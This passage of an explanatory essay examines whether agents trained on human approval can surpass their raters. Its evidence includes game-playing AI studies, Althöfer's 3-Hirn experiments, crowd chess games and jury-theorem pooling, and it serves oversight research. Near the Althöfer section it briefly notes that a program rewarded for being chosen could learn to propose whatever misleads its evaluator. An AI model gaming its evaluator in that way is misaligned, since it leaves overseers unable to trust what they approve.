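The remaining shortfall is also weak evidence of a ceiling. Both sets of weights used only 16 numbers to evaluate a chess position, too few to capture a grandmaster's judgement. Models that could combine the features in more complex ways predicted the annotators' judgements somewhat better, with up to 68.7% accuracy, but Wirth and Fürnkranz couldn't easily use them in Cuckoo. The original "hand-tuned" weights may also reflect more than human opinion. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland explain in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* that programmers usually change a weight, play many games against other programs and see whether the results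 improve. If Cuckoo's weights were set this way, the comparison was partly between expert opinion and game results.

### Repairing a damaged chess program

Gomboc and colleagues got a much better result from the same kind of data. They used 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant*, a series that publishes annotated games, with verdicts on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to one for White. To measure how well a program agreed with the annotators, they used Kendall's tau:

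$$\tau = \frac{S^{+} - S^{-}}{n}$$

$S^{+}$ is the number of pairs of positions, out of $n$, that the program and the annotators put in the same order, and $S^{-}$ is the number they put in opposite orders. If they agree on eight pairs out of ten and disagree on two, $\tau$ is $(8 - 2)/10 = 0.6$.

They first checked that the verdicts were worth learning from. Chess programs play better when they search deeper, so if the annotators were right about most positions, a deeper search should agree with them more, and it did. For Crafty, another strong open-source program, $\tau$ rose from 0.21 when it looked one move ahead to 0.64 at ten moves, counting each side's moves separately.

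Next they tested whether expert judgements could restore a weakened Crafty. They set 11 important weights to the same arbitrary value, and the program scored 2.4% over 400 games against the normal version. They then adjusted the weights step by step to raise $\tau$ on about 33,000 positions. After 300 rounds the program scored 51%, so expert judgements had brought it back to the strength its programmer had reached through years of tuning. The score later fell to 45% and then rose to 49.5%, but these changes may be noise.

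Several things could explain why this worked when Wirth and Fürnkranz fell short. Gomboc and colleagues kept the values of the rook and queen fixed, so Crafty never had to learn what the most valuable pieces were worth. They also compared positions from different games, and experts had judged that one side had a decisive advantage in more than a third of their positions, so their data contained many lopsided comparisons. No experiment has separated these possible explanations.

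The annotators' habits still hurt the program's play somewhat. When the researchers started from Crafty's normal weights and tuned them on a random sample of positions, the program ended up giving a large weight to its own king's safety and none to its opponent's. After 125 rounds of tuning, it scored only 34% in a 60-game match. The researchers traced the problem to the sample, in which some verdicts were far more common than others. Once each verdict appeared equally often, the imbalance between the two kings disappeared and the program was mostly competitive.

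Annotators also tend to give their verdict once the good move has been played. Of the 154,902 positions they called winning for White, all but 1,720 came just after White had moved. Gomboc and colleagues point out that a program trained on these verdicts could wrongly learn that being next to move is a disadvantage.

The experts and the programmer also disagreed about blocked pawns. Crafty's author had added a penalty to make the program avoid positions full of them, because human opponents play such positions better than it does. The experts saw nothing wrong with these positions, so one long tuning run began to remove the penalty. As in backgammon, the experts were judging how good a position would be for someone who knew how to play it.

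This experiment shows that expert judgements can be accurate enough to set the weights of a very strong program. It doesn't show whether they can make a program better than the experts, because the features, the search and most of the other weights already existed, and the goal was to match hand-tuning.

### Othello, where expert moves beat results

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip opposing discs that they trap between their own. Corner discs can never be flipped, so corners are valuable. Playing next to an empty corner is usually a mistake because it can let the opponent take the corner.

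In *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, Runarsson and Lucas (2014) trained evaluation functions on 1,000 games from the French Othello league. Their preference learner treated each move played as better than every other legal move, as Tesauro had done in backgammon. It played better than a temporal-difference learner that used the same games and the same description of the board but learned to predict who would win.

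A simple version of each program, with weights for single squares, suggests why. The learner trained on results learned that corners are good but not that the squares beside them are dangerous. By the end of a game, whoever holds the corner has often flipped the discs next to it, so the mistake of playing there no longer shows. The preference learner learned both, because strong players avoid those squares when they are dangerous.

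Expert choices also provide far more data per game than results do. The 1,000 games contained 1,000 results but yielded more than 400,000 comparisons between moves. This is a large advantage when games are scarce, but a smaller one when a program can generate as many games as needed by playing itself, as Tesauro's could.

Yet the preference learner also did well against programs that had played many thousands of training games. Runarsson and Lucas held a league of 17 programs that each looked just one move ahead, and their best preference learner won its match against every opponent. One opponent used the same board patterns but had learned its weights by temporal differences over a huge number of games, so this result is the opposite of Tesauro's. The toughest opponent, trained by a mixture of temporal differences and simulated evolution, lost by 865.5 to 1,134.5 over 2,000 games, a gap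 of about 47 points by the Elo formula.

The same rival did better than the preference learner against weak opponents. Runarsson and Lucas suggest this was because the rival's training included plenty of bad play, while the preference learner trained on a fixed set of games between strong players only and so learned less about exploiting mistakes.

These findings count against any general rule that learning from experts must do worse than learning from game results. But they are weak evidence about a cap, because only programs played in the league. The preference learner may have been better or worse than the people whose games it studied. Its preferences also came from the moves played, so it was penalised for preferring good moves that the players had overlooked. Logistello, which Runarsson and Lucas call the strongest Othello program, learned mainly from game results. It trained on positions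 from about 80,000 games between programs, with each position labelled by the final score.

### Raters who could not do the task themselves

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, the raters compared behaviour directly and kept doing so as the agent changed, which avoided two weaknesses of the board-game studies.

The raters were contractors, not experts. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison. The agent learned most of the tasks from between half an hour and five hours of one person's judgements, although it never saw the real reward.

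On some tasks, the agent trained on human judgements did better than one trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people sometimes give more helpful guidance than the reward does. A game may award points only when the player achieves something, whereas a rater can prefer a clip in which the player is getting closer to it. In such cases approval speeds up learning, but an agent trained longer on the real reward might still catch up.

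The most telling evidence against a cap at the raters' own skill at the task comes from a simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues trained to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. The raters would have had great difficulty making the robot do a backflip themselves, since that means choosing the forces on every joint many times a second, but they could see which of two attempts looked more like one. One stated aim of the work was to handle tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

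A backflip, however, is easy to judge. A clip of one or two seconds shows whether the robot turned over, and in Pong it can show whether the ball got past the paddle. The rater sees the result along with the action, which is rarely true of a chess sacrifice.

In a direct test in chess or Go, players of known strength would compare an agent's own moves in the middle of a game, without seeing the result. They would keep doing this as the agent improved, then play against it at the end. None of the board-game studies above did this. Their programs learned from old judgements or old games, and where anyone compared a program with its teacher, as Tesauro did, the program was weaker.

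## Can experts recognise good moves they would not have found?

The contractors who trained the backflipping robot could judge something they could not do themselves. Jan Leike, who worked on that experiment, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation" in most fields. He uses games as an example. People enjoy watching a game if they can tell who is ahead and who is making good moves, and a competition is interesting only if most of the audience could not play as well as the competitors. In chess, spectators can look at the material and the position, though Leike adds that evaluating a position well can be difficult.

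If this also holds when experts judge single moves, the ceiling argument loses the premise that raters fail to appreciate the same moves that they would fail to find. How much room this gives an agent depends on the gap between a rater's recognition skill and playing skill. In the notation of the three-move example,

$$\text{gap} = q(\hat a) - \sum_a p(a)\,q(a) = \sum_a p(a)\,\bigl[q(\hat a) - q(a)\bigr]$$

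The right-hand form averages how much better the rater's favourite move $\hat a$ is than the moves they play. In the example, the rater plays the retreat 60% of the time, and it is 0.05 worse than the pawn push, so the gap is $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$. The gap is wide only if the rater often overlooks a good move that they prefer once they see it. There is no gap if the rater considers the best move, dislikes it and plays their favourite instead.

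With enough time, experts can find many of the good single moves they would otherwise recognise only when shown. A chess position typically offers 30 to 40 legal moves, and an expert with an hour could look at each one and decide whether they approve of it. If experts judged moves far better than they chose them, they could improve their play just by going through the list. They can't check every plan this way, because a player who makes five moves in a row, with 35 options each time, has more than 50 million sequences to choose from, even before counting the opponent's replies. A rater might well approve a five-move plan that they would never have found.

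### Moves that come with a proof

Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Checking is easy because the grid contains everything the checker needs.

Even a modest chess player could approve a forced checkmate without being able to find it. Suppose an agent claims a mate in four moves, giving check each time, and the opponent has two legal replies to each check before the last. A rater who knows the agent's intended moves has to follow $2^3 = 8$ lines, each ending in a checkmate that any beginner can confirm. A player looking for the mate doesn't know which check to give, so with four possible checks each turn, there are $4^4 \times 2^3 = 2{,}048$ lines to examine.

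A quiet move, such as shifting a knight to a slightly better square, is harder to check. The opponent has about 35 replies instead of two. Even if the rater were told the best continuation after every reply, following the game for the same number of moves would mean checking $35^3 = 42{,}875$ lines. None of them would end in checkmate, so the rater would still have to judge the final positions by eye. Players ignore most of these lines, but knowing which ones to ignore is a large part of playing well. Checking a quiet move therefore takes much the same skill as choosing one.

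It is often easier to confirm that a move is bad than that it is good. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a programmer who is told exactly which line of code contains a bug and which input triggers it, and can quickly check the claim. Similarly, a rater who is shown the reply that wins the agent's queen can see at once that the move was a blunder. But to confirm that a move is sound, the rater has to be satisfied that no such reply exists.

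Faults that nobody points out are also central to a wider dispute about how easily work can be checked. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano the view that verifying solutions is generally easy. If so, people could delegate almost any kind of work, because they could tell whether it was done well. Wentworth disagrees, because he expects many of the ordinary goods in his own house to have faults that a buyer doesn't notice.

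Leike points out that people can compare smartphones much more easily than they can build one. But he also notes that nutritional supplements often don't work and may be contaminated. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out, and low-quality products flood the market. A forced checkmate is easy to judge, like a smartphone. A quiet move is more like a supplement, because a rater can look at it closely and still not see what matters.

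Leike himself leaves open how much easier evaluation is than generation without feedback from the real world. He asks whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it if the reviewer can't run it. A rater who judges a chess move before seeing how it plays out faces the same difficulty.

### Chess and Go on giant boards

Leike also appeals to computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems get harder as they grow. Problems in the class NP have solutions that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some of these problems can't be solved that quickly, so checking a solution is easier than finding one. However, NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this argument can't show that chess or Go moves are easy to check.

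Mathematicians apply the theory to board games by letting the board grow. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given chess position on an $n \times n$ board is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under a common rule that forbids immediately repeating a position. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time. For either game, no method can decide every position in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size.

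These results suggest that Sudoku is a poor comparison. A winning strategy must include an answer to every possible reply, so writing it out can take exponentially many lines. Unless NP equals EXPTIME, which hardly anyone expects, some winning positions on large boards have no short proof.

Checking whether a move wins is also nearly as hard as finding a winning move. A move wins exactly when it leaves the opponent in a lost position, so someone who could check moves perfectly could find a winning one by testing each legal move. A larger board has more moves to test, but their number grows more slowly than the work needed to check each one.

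These theorems remove one argument for a wide gap between recognising good moves and finding them, but they don't prove that the gap is narrow for human raters. They concern the hardest positions on ever larger boards and a judge who must never be wrong. Real chess has 64 squares, many of its positions are easy, and a rater can help the agent by ranking moves only a little better than the agent does. Finding out how well people recognise good moves requires experiments and case histories.

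### When experts preferred the worse play

Backgammon provides two cases in which experts had ample opportunity to recognise the better play. In the first, Tesauro reports that for 30 years experts opening with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 almost always used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, which is called slotting. The lone checker is exposed, but if the opponent fails to hit it, the player can quickly build a strong position there. The alternative is to split the two checkers at the back by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 Bill Robertie published an analysis that favoured splitting, based on having TD-Gammon play the positions out many times. A few top players tried splitting in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

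The experts almost certainly knew about the split, because it is a simple move in a position that arises at the start of the game, and they had decades to think about it. They still preferred the slot, which was the wrong choice. A rater from 1990 would have approved the slot, and an agent trained on that approval would have learned to slot too. For this decision, experts were no better at recognising the right move than at playing it.

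The other case comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit an enemy checker and occupy his 4 point, and the other two to occupy his 7 point. Robertie, Kent Goulding and Nack Ballard, all world-class commentators, approved of the play. Tesauro writes that it is hard to imagine a good human player doing anything else.

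TD-Gammon made the same first half of the play as Sylvester but used the rest of the roll to move two back checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. By its analysis, this was better than Sylvester's choice by nearly a tenth of a point per game. That margin is large at this level, where the right decision often depends on much smaller differences.

Tesauro also explains why experts would have rejected TD-Gammon's play if someone had suggested it. They believed, and played as if, the 21 point was a better defensive position than the 17 point and the 7 point was a better place to block the opponent than the 11 point. The ceiling argument depends on the premise that when experts judge positional moves by the same general principles they use to choose them, a mistaken principle causes the same error in both.

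After analysing dozens of TD-Gammon's games, Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, similarly thought that people could often calculate the better play in technical positions, but that the program had a definite edge in vague positional battles. He called its positional judgement "far better than mine". He said this because he had checked the difficult decisions by playing them out, so his praise doesn't show that he would have approved each move on sight.

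Tesauro picked the slot and the 4-4 because they were striking, so these examples don't show how often experts reject a better play, only that world-class experts can do so unanimously. This matters for another of Leike's arguments, which concerns scientific papers. Committees reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. They spend perhaps 12 hours reviewing a paper that took over 1,000 hours to write. The agreement between committees shows that reviewers respond to something real in the papers, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right, since Sylvester's commentators agreed completely and still rejected the better play.

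### Move 37, on the day and afterwards

On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally do this closer to the edge than AlphaGo did. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, so it is a useful case for examining whether experts can recognise a good move they probably would not have found.

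Professional commentators did not at first recognise AlphaGo's move 37 as good. A contributor to the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* describes the live broadcast with Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank. Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, assuming that the person relaying the moves had made a mistake. He and other commentators then could not understand the move, later said that such moves were known to be bad, and finally accepted it grudgingly. One player in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had seen comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at a move, apparently this one, but that is hearsay.

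Opinion of the shoulder hit changed quickly. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, a blog post dated the day of the game, called it "creative" and noted that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. Later analysis supports this view. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same move.

A rater who marked move 37 immediately would probably have penalised it, while one who waited until the evening might have rewarded it. It is hard to know how much of this change in opinion came from understanding the move. By the evening, people had seen the stone work well with others, but they also knew that AlphaGo had beaten Lee twice. Some may have praised the move because AlphaGo played it. An agent early in training has no such reputation, and a rater has good reason to think a strange move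 from it is a blunder.

Experts also made the opposite mistake. Lee won the fourth game after his own move 78, which Google also rated as a 1-in-10,000 choice and which people called brilliant. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond reviewed the game carefully and became convinced that the move didn't work. It won because AlphaGo answered it badly. A reward based on that one result would also have been misleading, but over many games an opponent that found the right answer would expose the flaw.

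The match fits poorly with Leike's argument about spectators. The contributor who described Redmond's reaction adds that ordinary viewers, and many players, can't tell who is winning a professional game unless an expert explains it. Sometimes the experts can't tell either. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says that commentators on the fifth game went back and forth about who was ahead, and that an early AlphaGo move looked like a mistake but could have been "a creative and effective new move". The audience could see who won the game, but not necessarily which moves were good.

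Seeing an agent win can change which moves experts approve of. DeepMind (2017) quoted Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, who said that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". If raters learn from an agent's results in this way, part of the agent's improvement comes from outcomes, even though the reward is approval.

### Do stronger players judge better?

The ceiling argument predicts that stronger players should also be better judges. Research on players' written comments about chess gives this some support. In *Picking the Amateur's Mind*, Scheible and Schütze (2014) collected 182 games that 130 chess.com members had annotated. They trained a program to guess from the comments alone whether a player's rating was in the upper or lower half of the range. The best version scored 75.3 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, against 33.6 for always giving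 the same answer. The best program for identifying the stronger of two players was right 64% of the time.

The comments suggest that weaker and stronger players look at different things. Weaker players wrote more about captures and individual pieces, and often stated the obvious. Stronger players wrote more about threats and weaknesses, and gave fuller positional analysis at important moments. But some of the useful clues to a player's strength had little to do with judgement. For example, weaker players tended to call the opponent "he", while stronger players wrote "white" or "black". Scheible and Schütze didn't check whether the players judged positions correctly.

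They cite a 1988 study that comes closer to the question. The psychologists Douglas Pfau and Martin Murphy had chess masters assess what players said about positions. Higher-rated players gave better accounts, as the ceiling argument would predict.

However, even a perfect correlation between playing and judging skill would not show how large the gap between them is. Suppose every player could recognise good moves as well as someone 300 Elo points stronger could find them. The best players would still be the best judges, but every player could train an agent to play 300 points better than they do. To measure the gap, a researcher would have to test the same people on both tasks, asking for their own move in a position and later asking them to rank a set of moves that includes better ones.

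### A chooser weaker than his programs

Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and amateur chess player, began a series of experiments in 1985 that comes close to such a test. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes a team of two chess programs and one person, which he called a "three-brain" and later wrote as 3-Hirn. Each program proposes a move. If they agree, the person must play that move. If they disagree, the person must pick one of the two.

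Althöfer compared this to a jury choosing between architects' designs for a stadium. He expected the programs to avoid simple tactical errors and the person to provide the long-term planning that programs of the time lacked. David Levy, an international master, had beaten the computer world champion Cray Blitz in 1984 by keeping the position closed and waiting for the program to weaken its own position with aimless moves.

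Althöfer made the choices himself. His rating was about 1900 to 1950, so he was stronger than the first programs he used but weaker than the later ones. *AEGON news 2* (Whittington, 1996) lists the results. The fourth column here is the team's rating minus the better program's rating.

| Year | Ratings of the two programs | Rating of 3-Hirn | Gain over the better program | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
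| 1985 | 1500 and 1500 | 1720 | 220 | 20 |
| 1987 | 1800 and 1800 | 2100 | 300 | 20 |
| 1989 | 1960 and 2090 | 2250 | 160 | 8 |
| 1992 | 2230 and 2260 | 2500 | 240 | 25 |
| 1993 | 2250 and 2260 | 2400 | 140 | 6 |
| 1994 | 2230 and 2260 | 2550 | 290 | 6 |
| 1995 | 2450 and 2390 | 2525 | 75 | 8 |

From 1989 onwards, Althöfer was a weaker player than either of the two chess programs on his team, yet the team always performed above both programs' ratings. By 1995, his expected score against them under the Elo formula was only about one point in 18 games. In a later version, each program listed several good moves and he chose from the combined list. Althöfer (1998) reports that this team beat the grandmaster Arthur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, in which the pieces start in a random arrangement.

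These results are the best evidence here that a person can improve the play of a much stronger program. Althöfer couldn't have found most of the moves himself, and he was far weaker than the programs at tactics. But he could apparently see which of two tactically sound moves fitted a better plan. So a rater's overall strength may matter less than their skill in the areas where the agent is weak.

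The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a match of eight games, luck can easily change a performance by 100 Elo points. The average gain over the better program in the 53 games from 1989 onwards is about 200 points, which luck is less likely to explain. But Whittington doesn't say how the programs got their ratings, and a rating earned mainly against other computers may not predict results against people. At the 1993 AEGON tournament, the team scored four points out of six, while a special version of one of its two programs entered alone and scored five.

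Besides choosing between moves, Althöfer also decided when to stop the programs, and gave them more time in tactically difficult positions. Isolating the value of his judgement would require comparing his team with the same programs, given the same thinking time, with a coin toss settling their disagreements. His 1985 article suggests another useful comparison, in which two people lead teams with identical programs and play each other. The result would show which person was better at recognising good moves, whatever their ratings as players.

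One of the first games shows the limits of choosing between programs' proposals. Althöfer was playing Axel Boldt, a club player, and had two different proposals to choose from on 21 of his 33 moves. He later found an immediate win on move 25 that neither program had suggested. On move 28, one program proposed a knight move and the other a queen move that would have left the position unclear. He chose the knight move, missing that Boldt could then sacrifice his queen and force checkmate. The program that proposed the knight move hadn't searched far enough ahead to find this either.

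Unlike an agent trained on approval, Althöfer's programs were built to find strong moves, and his choices didn't change what they proposed later. If training had rewarded a program each time he picked its move, the program could have learned to propose whatever he tended to pick, including attractive moves like that knight move. Leike makes a related exception to his own principle, warning that work designed to mislead an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work.

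## Do raters' errors cancel when many judgements are combined?

Althöfer chose alone, so nobody could warn him about Boldt's queen sacrifice. If a hundred people had been choosing, at least one would probably have seen it, but the others might still have outvoted that person.

Errors could cancel in two ways. A designer can ask many raters about the same move and follow the majority. Or a network can learn the general pattern in ratings of many different moves without copying the occasional mistakes, which could work even with a single rater. In either case, the resulting judge might rank moves better than any of the people who supplied the ratings. The agent trained on its approval would then be limited by the judge's skill at recognising good moves, which could be well above an individual rater's.

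### From one rater to a hundred and one

The classic argument for pooling is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose $n$ raters compare two moves, one of which is truly better. Each rater picks the better move with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, so one rater's mistake says nothing about whether another will make it. If $n$ is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

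$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three raters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than each rater alone.

With 101 raters, the average number of correct votes is 60.6, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{101 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 4.9$. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer votes are correct, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time.

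If the better move is a strange-looking sacrifice that each of 101 raters prefers only 40% of the time, it gets 40.4 votes on average and needs 51 to win. Adding more independent raters like these makes the sacrifice even less likely to win.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
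| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A real agent faces some decisions that most raters get right and some that most get wrong. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time on four-fifths of decisions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single rater is right on 56% of all decisions, while a panel of 101 is right on about 79%. Adding more raters can't raise this above 80%, because pooling removes random error but not bias that the raters share. On the remaining fifth of decisions, pooling makes the judgements worse, since the panel is almost always wrong where a single rater would be right 40% of the time.

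The votes don't show which kind of decision the panel faces. A panel that splits 60 to 41 in favour of the pawn push may be right about an ordinary position, or it may have missed a brilliant sacrifice. Asking more people gives a more precise estimate of the split but doesn't show which of these has happened.

The theorem also assumes that all raters are equally good. When they aren't, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and votes with four others who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 79% of the time, which is better than any of the four weaker raters alone but worse than the strong one.

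### Errors that raters share

Chess and Go experts read many of the same books and study the same famous games, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two raters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the raters always err together. If each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

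Independent raters would bring it down to $\sigma^2$ divided by their number, so the panel is worth only as many independent raters as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between raters' errors is $\rho = 0.1$, a panel of 101 is worth about nine independent raters. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent raters. Adding more raters never raises the effective number above $1/\rho$, which is ten here and about 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3.

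The three-move example shows where the correlation comes from. Rater $i$'s score for a move can be split into three parts:

$$j_i(a) = q(a) + b(a) + e_i(a)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the true winning chance, $b(a)$ is the error that all the raters share, and $e_i(a)$ is rater $i$'s own random error. If the scores in the earlier table are the raters' average opinion, the shared errors are +0.05 for the retreat, +0.03 for the pawn push and −0.12 for the sacrifice. Let each score's random error have a standard deviation of 0.10.

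A single rater now prefers the push to the retreat only 58% of the time, because random errors often outweigh the difference of 0.03 between the moves' average scores. Averaging the scores of 100 raters shrinks the random errors tenfold, and the panel prefers the push 98% of the time. But a single rater also prefers the sacrifice to the push about 24% of the time, while the panel practically never does. An agent trained on the panel's approval will reliably play the push and win 55% of its games, not the 60% it would win with the sacrifice, however large the panel is.

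The earlier bound says the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$ on a decision, and pooling reduces $\varepsilon$ to the size of the raters' shared error. How much this helps depends on the game and the raters. Pooling helps a great deal when the raters are beginners who overlook different things. A larger panel of the backgammon experts who preferred to slot for 30 years would not have improved that decision, because nearly all of them made the same mistake.

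### Champions against crowds

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov began an online chess game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on each of Black's moves. He won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

The World's votes were far from independent. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an online crowd in 1996, so the organisers appointed four young players to analyse the position and recommend moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of variations and updated it with suggestions and refutations from the online forum. Strong grandmasters sent her ideas, and amateurs checked lines with chess programs. Every move she recommended from the 10th to the 50th won the vote. On move 18, the other three analysts preferred a different move, but the voters followed her, by 43% to 35%.

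The team's best play therefore came from people finding flaws in each other's analysis and sharing what they found. This can correct an error most voters would otherwise have made, which a simple vote can't. But it also meant that thousands of votes depended on much the same analysis. On move 54, Krush and the forum recommended pushing a pawn, and the voters agreed. Later computer analysis found that this was a losing mistake and that either of the moves proposed by the other three analysts would have held the draw.

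Kasparov also read the team's forum during the game, and cheating corrupted the vote on move 59. The result is weak evidence about the value of combining 50,000 independent judgements.

A crowd did better in 2025, when members of the website Chess.com drew a six-week game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, as TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. They played freestyle chess, which randomises the starting positions of the back-row pieces, so the voters couldn't rely on memorised openings. Carlsen said the crowd had played "very, very sound chess".

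The team playing Carlsen nearly lost a piece on move five, when 35% of voters chose a bishop move that would have let him win one. It finished only 700 votes behind the move that won the vote. According to *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, the bishop move had been leading until a "massive team discussion effort" turned people against it. The move looked strong because it pinned a knight against the queen, so many voters were drawn to the same mistake. More votes from similar voters would have confirmed the mistake. The team avoided it because people who had seen the refutation could show it to the others, and a lost piece is easy to recognise once someone points it out.

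Positional errors are harder to correct by combining votes. However, on move 12 of its game against Carlsen, the World voted to push a pawn, and one of its coaches said that the team felt "demoralized" afterwards. Carlsen, the world's best player, was pleased to see the move and realised only later that it was good. This is a single case, but it shows that a vote can sometimes do better than expert opinion.

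The World had 143,000 players, but they cast only 508,000 votes in total, an average of about 16,000 per move and between three and four per player. Five coaches, including a grandmaster, guided the players, who posted more than 30,000 comments. The players also had plenty of time to consult chess engines, which are far stronger than Carlsen. If even a few did so and shared the results, the World's strength came partly from engines rather than from pooling human judgement.

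Other such games had mixed results. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a team of around 70,000 in the previous year's event. Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014 and drew with another in 2002, when he was 11. The crowds were probably much stronger than their typical members, but they did not beat a reigning or former world champion in any of these games. No one compared the crowds with their best players, who might have done as well alone.

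### Five professionals against AlphaGo

Five Go professionals, Chen Yaoye, Zhou Ruiyang, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing, played as a team against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. All five had won world titles, but they resigned after 254 moves.

They did not vote independently either. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* describes the format as "Consultation Go", in which team members may talk during the game. The federation thought that playing five against one put more pressure on the team. The players had to spend part of their two and a half hours reaching agreement, and they treated the event light-heartedly.

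The five players' single game against AlphaGo could hardly have shown whether consulting each other helped. Suppose AlphaGo was 600 Elo points stronger than any one of them, and working together made them 200 points stronger. Their chance of winning would have risen only from about 3% to 9%. AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 that week, so the team would probably have lost whether pooling their judgement helped a lot or not at all.

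While other professionals were analysing the game, Ke Jie pointed out an unusual move that AlphaGo could play, and his colleagues teased him about it. AlphaGo then played the move. If those professionals had been rating AlphaGo by majority vote, they would probably have marked it down for the move, even though Ke Jie had recognised it.

### When a network learns from noisy judgements

A reward model can also combine judgements on different positions. Suppose a rater compares thousands of pairs of moves and picks the better move 60% of the time, with errors that follow no pattern. A network can't predict the errors, so its best prediction is a 60% chance that the rater will prefer the better move. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the better move then gets a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the other. The agent maximises its reward, so it always plays the better move, even though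 the rater picks it only 60% of the time.

The same thing happens in reverse if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the rater prefers the better move only 40% of the time when that move gives up material. The network can learn this like anything else about the rater. If it does, the gap becomes −0.41, and the agent always declines the sacrifice. In the jury theorem, this corresponds to a panel of unlimited size. One rater is enough to produce this result, provided there is enough data and the network recognises which positions are alike.

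Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested a similar idea by training networks to predict the next move in human chess games, then checking whether the networks played better than the people they had learned from. The networks learned by imitation rather than from approval, but the experiment shows how much strength a learner can gain from averaging out people's errors.

The games came from the roughly one billion recorded on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each network was trained only on games between players rated at or below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received the games as text and were given no view of the board, no rules and no reward for winning. Zhang and colleagues measured each network's strength over 300 games against versions of Stockfish, which they had first rated against other programs on Lichess.

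The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the first network's rating nearer to 1450. The ratings use Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo. By the Elo formula, a lead of 450 points gives the first network an expected score of about 0.93 points per game against the strongest players in its training data.

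The gain depended on how the network chose its moves. It gives every move a probability, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how it uses them. In the usual form, it plays move $a$ with probability

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature $\tau = 1$, the network plays each move with the probability it assigns to a person playing it. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, it plays the most likely move more and more often.

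Suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six make six different mistakes. A network that has learned their habits perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At 0.5 this rises to 73%, and at 0.25 to 98%. At low temperatures, the network in effect plays the move that would win a vote among the players it learned from. The best move can win without a majority because the mistakes split the rest of the vote.

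If the six players all make the same blunder, that blunder has a probability of 0.6. The network then plays the best move only 16% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, and almost never plays it at the lowest temperatures. Tesauro's comparison training also favoured the most frequent move and had a similar weakness.

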